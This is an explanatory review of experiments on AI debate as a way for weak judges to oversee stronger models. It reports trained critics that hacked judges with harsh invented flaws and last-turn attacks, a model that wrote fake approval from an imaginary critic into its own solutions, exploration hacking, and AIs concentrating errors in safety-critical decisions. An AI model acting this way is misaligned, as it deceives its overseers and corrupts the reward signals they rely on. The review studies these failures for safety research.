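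Elasky and colleagues describe a case that shows both conditions. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. A tree with three nodes, for example, has a total of at least 5. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the program would accept the impossible request *n* = 3, *s* = 3, the judge only had to confirm the mistake. It worked through that case itself and rejected the program.

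In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that gave the program a special rule for zero, which the code did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. This judge checked claims for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it.

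The two conditions always occurred together in the first five pairs, so the experiment can't show which of them matters, or whether both are just signs of a more capable model. Some evidence also suggests that even the better judges were following the critic. In a later version of the work, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues thought that much of the benefit probably came from judges agreeing, without checking, with a critic that was usually right. Their figures on how often judges checked claims cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases where a judge trusted a mistaken critic.

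Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, 94 to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only that message or the full exchange. Further rounds also didn't help in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. In theory, extra rounds let a weak judge settle harder questions. These tasks may not need them, since a single failing input is enough to refute a program. Models may also need training before they can use a second or third turn well.

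### Is it still debate?

One reader of the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. The reader thought that oversight research should test adversarial debate, in which one side tries to win with a false answer, and that anything else was only a way to get better performance from existing models. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial.

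The 2018 rules also allowed debaters to agree, so that freedom alone is not the problem. But that game was zero-sum, so a debater could always gain by making the judge reject its opponent. In the game Elasky and colleagues have in mind, two players who agree earn nothing if they are right and both lose if they are wrong. This rewards a critic more directly for being correct, but someone must know when both players are wrong. None of their models had yet trained under these or any other debate-based rewards, and their critics were ordinary chatbots giving an honest second opinion.

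The objection is fair as far as safety is concerned. The case for debate is that honest debaters beat dishonest ones, and this experiment had no dishonest ones. However, experiments that tell a chatbot to lie are not much better, because the chatbot has not been trained to do so. Elasky and colleagues' result is more useful to a company that already uses a weak model to grade a stronger one. Adding a critic would often improve the grades, if the critic is good enough.

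The same reader doubted the scoring. If half of the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it could look worse for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues calculated that the effect explained about 1 of the 14 points gained by the larger Qwen models on programming. They also reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by about 8 points for that pair and 11 points for each of the two pairs on logic puzzles. Debate still did better than consultancy, but by less than the original figures suggested.

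### The same results against different baselines

Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 76% of the time after debates. This is 28 points better than the judge did alone and 22 points better than it did after consultancy, but 16.5 points worse than when it could read the story. Debate looks like a great success compared with the first two, but someone who expected it to replace reading the text would call it a failure.

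When nothing is hidden, the judge's accuracy with the bare answer is the most demanding of the simple baselines. Elasky and colleagues added mathematics to their later experiments and reported enough figures to make both comparisons:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +18.7 |
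| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.8 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +3.4 | −5.0 |

On mathematics, gpt-oss's judge did just as well when it saw only the answer as it did with debate. Debate scored higher than consultancy because letting the proposer defend its answer had lowered the judge's score by about 7 macro-F1 points, and adding a critic reversed that drop. For the larger Qwen models on mathematics, about two-thirds of the apparent gain from debate disappears when the baseline is the answer alone instead of consultancy. On logic puzzles, the choice of baseline makes little difference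 to the conclusion, which is the best reason to believe those results.

For training, the right comparison for debate is a judge that sees only the answer. A company that uses RLAIF already has a model that grades answers this way, so debate has to grade better than that model to be worth the extra compute. Consultancy is useful for studying how easily a judge is misled, but few developers would choose it to grade answers.

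Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because it can hide how often judges accept wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses, and judges were about equally likely to accept its case whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, a second model argues against it. Suppose the first model is right on 80 questions out of 100. A judge who always accepts its answer will be right 80% of the time. A judge who also hears an opponent might accept 68 of the 80 right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 78%. The second judge is slightly less accurate but accepts half as many wrong answers. In the experiments, judges in open debates did slightly worse than those in open consultancy when the model was right and much better when it was wrong. On the tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy still had higher overall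 accuracy.

### Best-of-N as a trial run

Best-of-N gives debaters a little of the pressure to win that training would, but results so far have been inconsistent. Khan and colleagues found that it helped debate, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy. Elasky and Nakasako found that best-of-4 raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy as a judge on ARC-AGI from 72.6% to 80.1% after debates with a single proposer, but accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On their easier programming tasks, best-of-4 helped consultancy slightly more than debate.

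In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, turned best-of-N into a more careful rehearsal for training. They measured how often the proposer's chosen answer was correct, since the aim of training is a model that gives better answers. The procedure for each question was as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, and then 50 critiques of each one.
2. A weaker model judges every pair of solution and critique, and gives a probability that the solution is right.
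3. Each solution receives the score it would get, on average, against a critic who picks the most damaging of *m* critiques.
4. The proposer picks the best of *n* solutions by that score, and the researchers check whether it is correct.

Raising *n* puts more pressure on the proposer to win, and raising *m* does the same for the critic. Researchers can calculate the effects of both afterwards from the same pool of text. With *n* = 10, the top solution in a pool of 50 has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random pick. The method also works on a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain. It costs less than training but is still expensive. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brings the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so Arcadia Alignment's main results cover just 28 questions.

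Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but made the programs worse, a small-scale example of judge hacking. Adding a critic stopped the decline. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming and ARC-AGI puzzles, in contrast to the earlier findings about extra rounds, but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. On programming and ARC-AGI, debate also did better than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in.

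Making the critic more persuasive had almost no effect on the accuracy of the chosen solutions. This is awkward for debate, because self-play is supposed to help by improving both sides together. A follow-up suggested that extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them, and that picking the most damaging critique usually added little. Arcadia Alignment warn that the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter, and that their method is too noisy to detect small gains.

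One of their transcripts shows that selecting for persuasion can reward a confident miscalculation. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic accepted this figure and raised only general doubts, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a more persuasive critique, the critic claimed that the correct figure was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, since it takes one step to reach the first endpoint and four more on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not notice that the critic's figure was wrong too. Such a miscalculation might work equally well against a correct program.

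### What best-of-N cannot reach

Best-of-N only selects from what the model already writes. Suppose that some trick always wins over the judge, so that the proposer picks it whenever it appears among the samples. How often the trick gets used then depends on how often the model produces it in the first place:

| How often the model produces the trick | How often best-of-10 uses it | How often best-of-1,000 uses it |
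|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40% | Almost always |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Taking the best of *N* samples can make a behaviour at most *N* times as common. A trick that appears once in 100,000 samples would show up in about one in 10,000 debates under best-of-10, and a researcher with 28 questions would almost certainly not see it.

Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-N because its effects build up, whereas best-of-N draws every sample from the same unchanged model. A training run with a million samples would contain the trick about ten times. If the model gets a high reward each time, it becomes more likely to use the trick and be rewarded again. If each round of training doubled the trick's frequency, it would appear in about 1% of answers after ten rounds and about two-thirds after sixteen, though real training is less regular than this.

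Arcadia Alignment regard success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It is clearly not sufficient, because a model might learn a trick in training that best-of-N never samples. They are particularly concerned about tricks that fool the judge on every question, which training could reinforce across thousands of problems, while best-of-N starts afresh on each one. Whether success under best-of-N is necessary is more doubtful, because useful skills can be rare too. If today's models almost never write a rebuttal that exposes a clever lie, best-of-N will show no benefit from rebuttals, even though training might teach the models to write them.

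## What happens when language models are trained to win debates?

Training can turn a debater's rare trick into a habit, so researchers have to train debaters to find out whether debate still favours honest answers. Groups at Anthropic and New York University did so in 2023 and 2024, and two larger experiments followed in 2026. Critics learned to hack the judge in one of these, while debate reduced reward hacking in the other.

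### Early training runs on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 on the QuALITY reading questions. Two copies of the model read a passage, and each wrote one statement arguing for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. A judge without access to the passage then read both statements. Training rewarded the copy whose answer the judge preferred and penalized the other, with larger rewards and penalties when the preference was stronger. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers.

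After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge, trained on the same questions without any statements, stayed at about 67%. But for any given judge, Radhakrishnan found no strong link between its accuracy and the skill of two evenly matched debaters. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from training the judge, which requires an answer key.

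Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated the two effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts in earlier debates, then left this judge unchanged while they trained Llama 3 8B to debate. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. They played out the debate from both and used a variant of direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

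The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that training started from. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although training did not reward the debaters for making the judge more accurate. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

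The debaters had learned to use nearly twice as many quoted words, while the consultants used 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves. Having an opponent therefore seems to have encouraged debaters to give better evidence. But rebuttals contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other.

Both experiments assigned an answer to each debater, so they couldn't show whether training teaches a model to give better answers. The 2026 experiments let the model choose its own answer and measured how often it was right.

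### Critics that learned to condemn everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on MATH, a set of school competition problems. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then decided whether to accept the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer without a critic, as a likely lower limit, and a proposer rewarded directly from the answer key, as a likely upper limit.

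Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between the two limits. When the Qwen model judged copies of itself, the runs differed little because it could recognise almost every correct solution from the start. The ranking of the runs is tentative, since it comes from one random seed and the researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer alone.

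Meanwhile, the judge, Llama, got worse and began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 steps of the longer debate. The critics had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had a flaw. In the longer debates, they also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

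Solutions probably kept improving, even though the judge rejected many correct ones, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and half of the attempts are correct. The average acceptance rate is then 6%, with correct attempts 4 percentage points above it and wrong ones 4 points below. This signal is weak, but it favors correct solutions. It would disappear only if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

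Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, gave it no incentive to be honest, and let it speak last. They expected the same problem with other models and other types of question. They suggested heavily penalizing a critic when the proposer could show that its criticism was spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They didn't know whether such repairs would eventually produce robust rules or whether each would only lead to a subtler failure.

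That worry is reasonable, because somebody has to decide whether a criticism is spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the debaters can try to manipulate that verdict too. Simultaneous final statements would remove the critic's advantage, but then neither debater could answer a false claim in the other's statement.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems in their August 2026 paper. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

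They compared four ways of producing the reward:

| Version | What the model writes | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | A solution | The judge's opinion of the solution |
| Debate | A solution, then a critique | The judge's opinion after reading both |
| Debate with a rebuttal | A solution, a critique and a reply | The judge's opinion after reading all three |
| Answer key | A solution | Whether the final answer is correct |

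Only the last version used correct answers for training. In the others, the researchers used them only to measure what was happening, because a developer who had the correct answers would not need a judge. All the players could reason privately before they wrote anything for the judge. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The formula is

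(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects.

Like macro-F1, this measure can reveal a problem that accuracy hides. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, one judge might accept all 70 along with 28 of the 30 wrong ones, while another accepts 50 of the correct solutions and 8 of the wrong ones. Both give the right verdict 72 times, but the first scores 0.22 on this measure and the second 0.42. The first judge barely distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, as happens when a model learns to make every answer convincing.

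Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's score on this measure steadily declined. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained there.

Peak accuracy on the held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues express the benefit as the share of the gap that debate recovered:

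(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%.

In other words, debate helped the model solve about two more problems in every hundred, out of a possible gain of nearly five.

The 45% is uncertain, partly because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if the true answer-key peak were 76.3%, but only 37% if it were 78.3%. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than the other method that relied on the judge. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also combines three runs without a critic and four debate runs that used different word limits and, in one case, a different prompt.

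Kenton and colleagues care more about accuracy not declining than about the extra 2 points. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that peaks and then gets worse. This advantage would be smaller for a developer who could check even a modest sample of answers. That developer could train without a critic, stop near peak accuracy, and lose only about 2 points.

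Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

### What the models learned to write

When there was no critic, the model started inserting comments into its solutions as if the judge or an opposing debater had already read and approved the work. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

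One of the paper's examples is a problem about nine letters. During the day, a boss puts the letters on top of a secretary's pile in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The model added remarks in which an imaginary critic found no flaws, and called the problem an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the reasoning, including the mistake, and accepted the answer.

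The model did not use these tricks against a real critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic's contributions were mixed. In one debate, the model worked out that a quantity could not fall below a certain value, then assumed it could reach that value. The critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that no suitable numbers would produce it, and the judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer. In another, the critic claimed that a sound solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

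Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even though most were instructed to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth before winning. Critics told instead to make the strongest possible case against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

Kenton and colleagues mostly accept this in their summary of the work. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, whose job is to argue one side regardless of the truth. On this view, a lying critic is tolerable as long as the solutions are correct, because only the solutions matter after training.

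However, the same model plays both roles. The researchers say they use debate mainly because rewarding bad behaviour in training might teach a model a general willingness to cheat. If rewarding a model for tampering with a test can do this, rewarding it for bluffing as a critic might too. Using separate models would reduce the risk but double the memory required. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work, so it is too early to conclude that the critic's lies are harmless.

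They investigated why critics weren't more useful. In one experiment, they used the answer key to reward the critic for classifying solutions as correct or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The critic could recognise wrong answers but struggled to persuade the judge. Perhaps the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or perhaps the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. Either would suggest that a better judge might help more than a better critic.

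Another experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. When trained with the answer key, the model improved quickly on those problems but did less well on new ones. The gap in reward between old and new problems grew much less when the model was trained with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, while each mathematics problem requires somewhat different skills. If so, a model can learn to fool the judge from relatively few examples and then do it on every question, so even a small number of questions on which hacking works is a reason to worry.

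### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which left it able to solve almost no problems on its own. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge even faster. Adding a critic helped, and following the critic with a rebuttal helped more, bringing accuracy close to what ordinary debate had reached with the normal judge.

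In early trials with the normal judge, whose performance was already holding up, a rebuttal had made no difference. The contrast is some of the best evidence from training that extra rounds can compensate for a weak judge, as the theory suggests. But the debates were not especially impressive to read. Critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the model had misread the question, and the model replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. In one case the critic told the judge only to look carefully at some calculus, and the rebuttal explained that the calculus was standard. The judge then reached the right verdict, so even a poor exchange can be useful.

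In another test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. Early in training it obeyed, though not always subtly. One solution showed that its method had failed and then gave an answer anyway. But a correct solution is usually easier to defend, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the instruction. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a model with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. Debate again did better at protecting the judge.

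With the weakened judge, they also gave both sides dishonest instructions. The critic was told to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones, so at first the two players were effectively working together to make the judge accept wrong answers. Training ended this cooperation because the critic earned nothing by helping its opponent win, and the accuracy of solutions recovered about as well as in ordinary debate. However, the critic kept inventing flaws in correct solutions, which still earned it points, and the judge kept believing many of them.

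Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. A model told to deceive can discard the instruction as soon as honesty is rewarded more, but one that acquired a deceptive aim during earlier training might keep that aim.

### Why the two 2026 experiments disagree

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
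| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average of eight votes |
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability already | Harder, with more room to improve |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens, or well over 500 words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Effect on the judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Remained reliable for much longer than without a critic |
| Effect on solutions | More accurate | More accurate, then steady |

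Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems mattered. They point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of them and recognise correct solutions, and suggest that this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems may encourage hacking because they leave the critic fewer real mistakes to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic facing a perfect judge can win only 10% of debates and must bluff to win more. If 70% are correct, it can win 30% honestly and has more to gain from learning to find real mistakes.

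But hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that the model's accuracy then collapsed, which was worse than anything Wells and colleagues saw, since their proposers continued to improve. Both experiments therefore support the conclusion that a critic will hack the judge unless something stops it. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen by default with current models and debate rules.

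There is more direct evidence that two other differences mattered than that the difficulty of the problems did. The word limit mattered, because the same team got opposite results with and without it. The quality of the judge also mattered, because debate protected the weakened Gemini judge much less well than the normal one. Llama 3.1 8B was probably a weak judge for this purpose, and its critics could write several times as much. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time across both set-ups, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

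The critic's having the last word is a less convincing explanation, because critics also spoke last in the main Gemini debates, where the judge still performed well. A final turn is probably most harmful when the critic has enough room to use it and the judge can't check the critic's claims.

The results were similar across word limits on these problems, but a critic of a long research project or computer program might need far more than 150 words. A developer would then have to choose between a limit too short for the critic to explain its objections and one long enough for it to overwhelm the judge.

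Several alternatives to the word limit or to debate itself failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, led to faster hacking because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model focused on formatting. In preliminary trials, debate with the option of a draw did no better than no critic. This is some evidence against the idea that letting critics concede would make them more honest, but the trials were too limited to rule it out.

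A frozen critic also did no better than having none, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside its opponent. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that a better critic made little difference. The reason may be that a model trained for thousands of steps against one unchanging critic has time to find the objections that critic never makes, which best-of-N does not allow. If so, a trained critic is useful only when the model it criticizes is also being trained.

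### A test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol designed to stop obfuscated arguments. They concluded that training had failed to produce the behaviour the theory describes, and attributed the failure to the theory's assumptions. Their experiment could be an important challenge to the theory, but only if it tested the protocol fairly.

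The researchers used the QuALITY reading questions and started with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The prover broke down a claim about an answer, the estimator assigned probabilities, and two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, gave the final verdicts. The prover's reward was meant to encourage it to find mistakes in the estimator's probabilities and to reach correct answers. The researchers later repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

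In the original theoretical game, the estimator's score is the negative of the prover's, so it learns by competing. Guan and Hou instead trained it to match the larger models' labels for individual subclaims. This is a reasonable way to get accurate probabilities, but it requires reliable labels, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

Their results for each assumption were as follows:

| Assumption | What Guan and Hou measured | What happened | What it means for the theory |
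|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Squared error of its probabilities | No consistent improvement | A small model found the task hard, even with labels |
| The argument is stable | Whether subclaims were relevant to the claim above | Subclaims drifted off the subject | Little, because a relevant argument can still be unstable |
| Each side finds its best strategy | The prover's reward, and how much training changed it | Reward was near zero or negative, with almost no change in the prover | The prover had barely learned anything |
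| The final verdict is reliable | Agreement between repeated verdicts | Rewards had little connection with correctness | The reward was too noisy to teach much |

The most serious problem is that the prover barely changed. Guan and Hou updated it once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contained only 20 updates. They acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The theorem describes what happens when both sides play well, so an experiment with a barely trained prover cannot test whether the theorem's conclusion is true.

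Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not just a result of small models. This is hard to accept given the limitations they list, which include the size of the models, the shallow debates and the lack of direct supervision of how the prover divided claims. The larger models didn't do noticeably better, but an 8-billion-parameter model is still small for this task, and that run took four days to complete 120 iterations. They also didn't build a test with deliberately obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle.

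Guan and Hou's more general point, that training may never reach the equilibrium, is sound, and theorists acknowledge it too. The experiment is best understood as evidence that prover-estimator debate is hard to set up with small models. Guan and Hou sensibly suggest checking the verdicts first, then training the estimator separately, then letting the two sides compete, and finally testing obfuscation.

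Kenton and colleagues have better evidence about whether training stabilizes, although they used a simpler game. They had versions of the generator and critic play against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the generator at about 40%, and neither showed clear cycles. This is encouraging, but the players may not have reached an equilibrium. They may have stopped improving because the learning rate was low or the judge's feedback was too noisy to learn from.

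### What a proof could have predicted

Theorists could have predicted that critics would learn to bluff. In both 2026 experiments, a critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions when the critic concedes and 80% when it invents a flaw. The critic's expected reward is then 0.05 if it is honest and 0.20 if it lies, so training will favour lying. This incentive is absent from a proof that assumes a perfect judge, because inventing a flaw would gain the critic nothing, but simple arithmetic is enough to predict it once the judge can make mistakes.

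Researchers could also have foreseen, without training a 30-billion-parameter model, that speaking last would be an advantage and would give the critic a motive to save its attack for the end. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had already shown that the order of play could matter, and a theorist could work out when a final, unanswered claim would change a fallible judge's verdict. Training did show that a model could discover this strategy by itself, including making a false concession before the attack.

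It is much harder to see how a proof could have predicted which errors the judges would make. Researchers already knew from other experiments that AI judges can prefer longer answers, but they had to run the training to learn that this would let critics win almost every debate. It was even harder to anticipate that the model would write the judge's approval into its own solutions.

Researchers also had to train models to find out how much damage the judge's errors would do. In one experiment, solutions kept improving while critics misled the judge, but in another, the solutions' accuracy collapsed. Theory can explain both outcomes afterwards, because a model can learn from a bad judge as long as correct solutions still get higher rewards on average. But it can't predict how quickly a critic will remove that difference.

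Experiments were better than theory at finding the judges' particular weaknesses, though theorists could have found some of the faults in the rules without experiments. Theorists can now use the results to make their models of judges more realistic. For example, they could study a judge who becomes more likely to reject a correct answer as the critique gets longer, and ask which rules would still make honesty the best strategy. An experimenter would have to measure how quickly that likelihood rises, and again whenever the judge or the type of question changed.

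## Could experiments on today's models miss the failures that matter most?

Kenton and colleagues could tell when a model was fooling its judge because they had the correct answer to every problem. Developers will need debate most where nobody has the answers, and eventually where AI systems know more than the people supervising them. Some theorists doubt that researchers can learn much about those cases from experiments on today's models.

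The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has set out these doubts most fully. It wrote in its May 2025 research agenda that "pure empirics based on current models may be too weak for sufficient safety". The team runs and funds experiments itself, so its objection is to relying on them alone. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and other members helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant, of which $52 million depends on recruitment and computing needs.

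### What today's tests leave out

The need for known answers limits the questions researchers can use. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may also be unusually easy to oversee. If so, the tests would miss the failures researchers are looking for. A competition problem has one answer, and a person can usually demonstrate a mistake in the solution. Safety researchers may have to judge questions with no known answer, such as whether experimental results from one model apply to the next.

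Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such problems hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. If those physicists had judged debates, they would have rewarded an AI system for defending the aether. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through further experiments and a better theory. But developers may not be able to correct a mistaken safety assessment in time, because they could deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

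In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways to study AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can experiment on the most capable models available, design small experiments that reproduce one expected obstacle, or model the future system mathematically. He thinks AI companies mostly do the first, and that researchers who don't work hard at imitating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "can just miss effects".

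One of his examples was about debate. Today's models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can argue for hours. If long debates fail because the debaters are weak, experiments with those debaters can't show whether long debates between strong ones would favour the truth. This may be one reason so many experiments have found little benefit from extra rounds.

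Irving also distrusts the assumption that good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and Irving accepted that stronger models may generalise better, but he thought developers were relying on this too heavily.

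### Errors in the worst places

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions and gets 1,000 of them (0.1%) wrong. Suppose also that 1,000 of the decisions are critical to safety, such as whether another model has passed a security test. If the errors are scattered at random, about one will affect a critical decision. If the system can choose where to make its errors, it can get every critical decision wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time.

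A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about ten errors in either case. An auditor might notice that all ten were the same kind, but only after recognising them as errors, which is hard when the auditor lacks knowledge that the system has.

Theory can also miss the failures that matter most. According to UK AISI, proofs from learning theory usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated error rate, and treat the failures as random. In the worst case for safety, though, the model controls which failures occur.

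Bowkis and his co-authors argue that even when a model doesn't plan this, training on human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers miss. Suppose a research agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 90, and training removes 80 of those. The reviewers now see only ten errors and may conclude that the agent has become very reliable. But it still makes the ten they can't see, which are now half of its remaining errors.

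Even a system that makes no errors could cause harm, and an accuracy score would not detect it. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) imagines a research assistant whose answers are all reasonable but which steers its users away from a promising line of work, or gradually builds a weakness into their code. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth may still leak information through the transcript.

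### Training that only looks finished

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the behaviour that a model produces during training. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might be able to make an argument that would help people detect a certain kind of lie, but never make it. Its win rate would level off and training would seem to have reached an equilibrium, even though a better strategy was available. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it may avoid the argument too.

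Kenton and colleagues' test of whether their debaters had stopped improving matches them against earlier and later opponents. It can show that debaters are still learning or cycling through the same strategies, but it can't reveal an argument that no version ever used.

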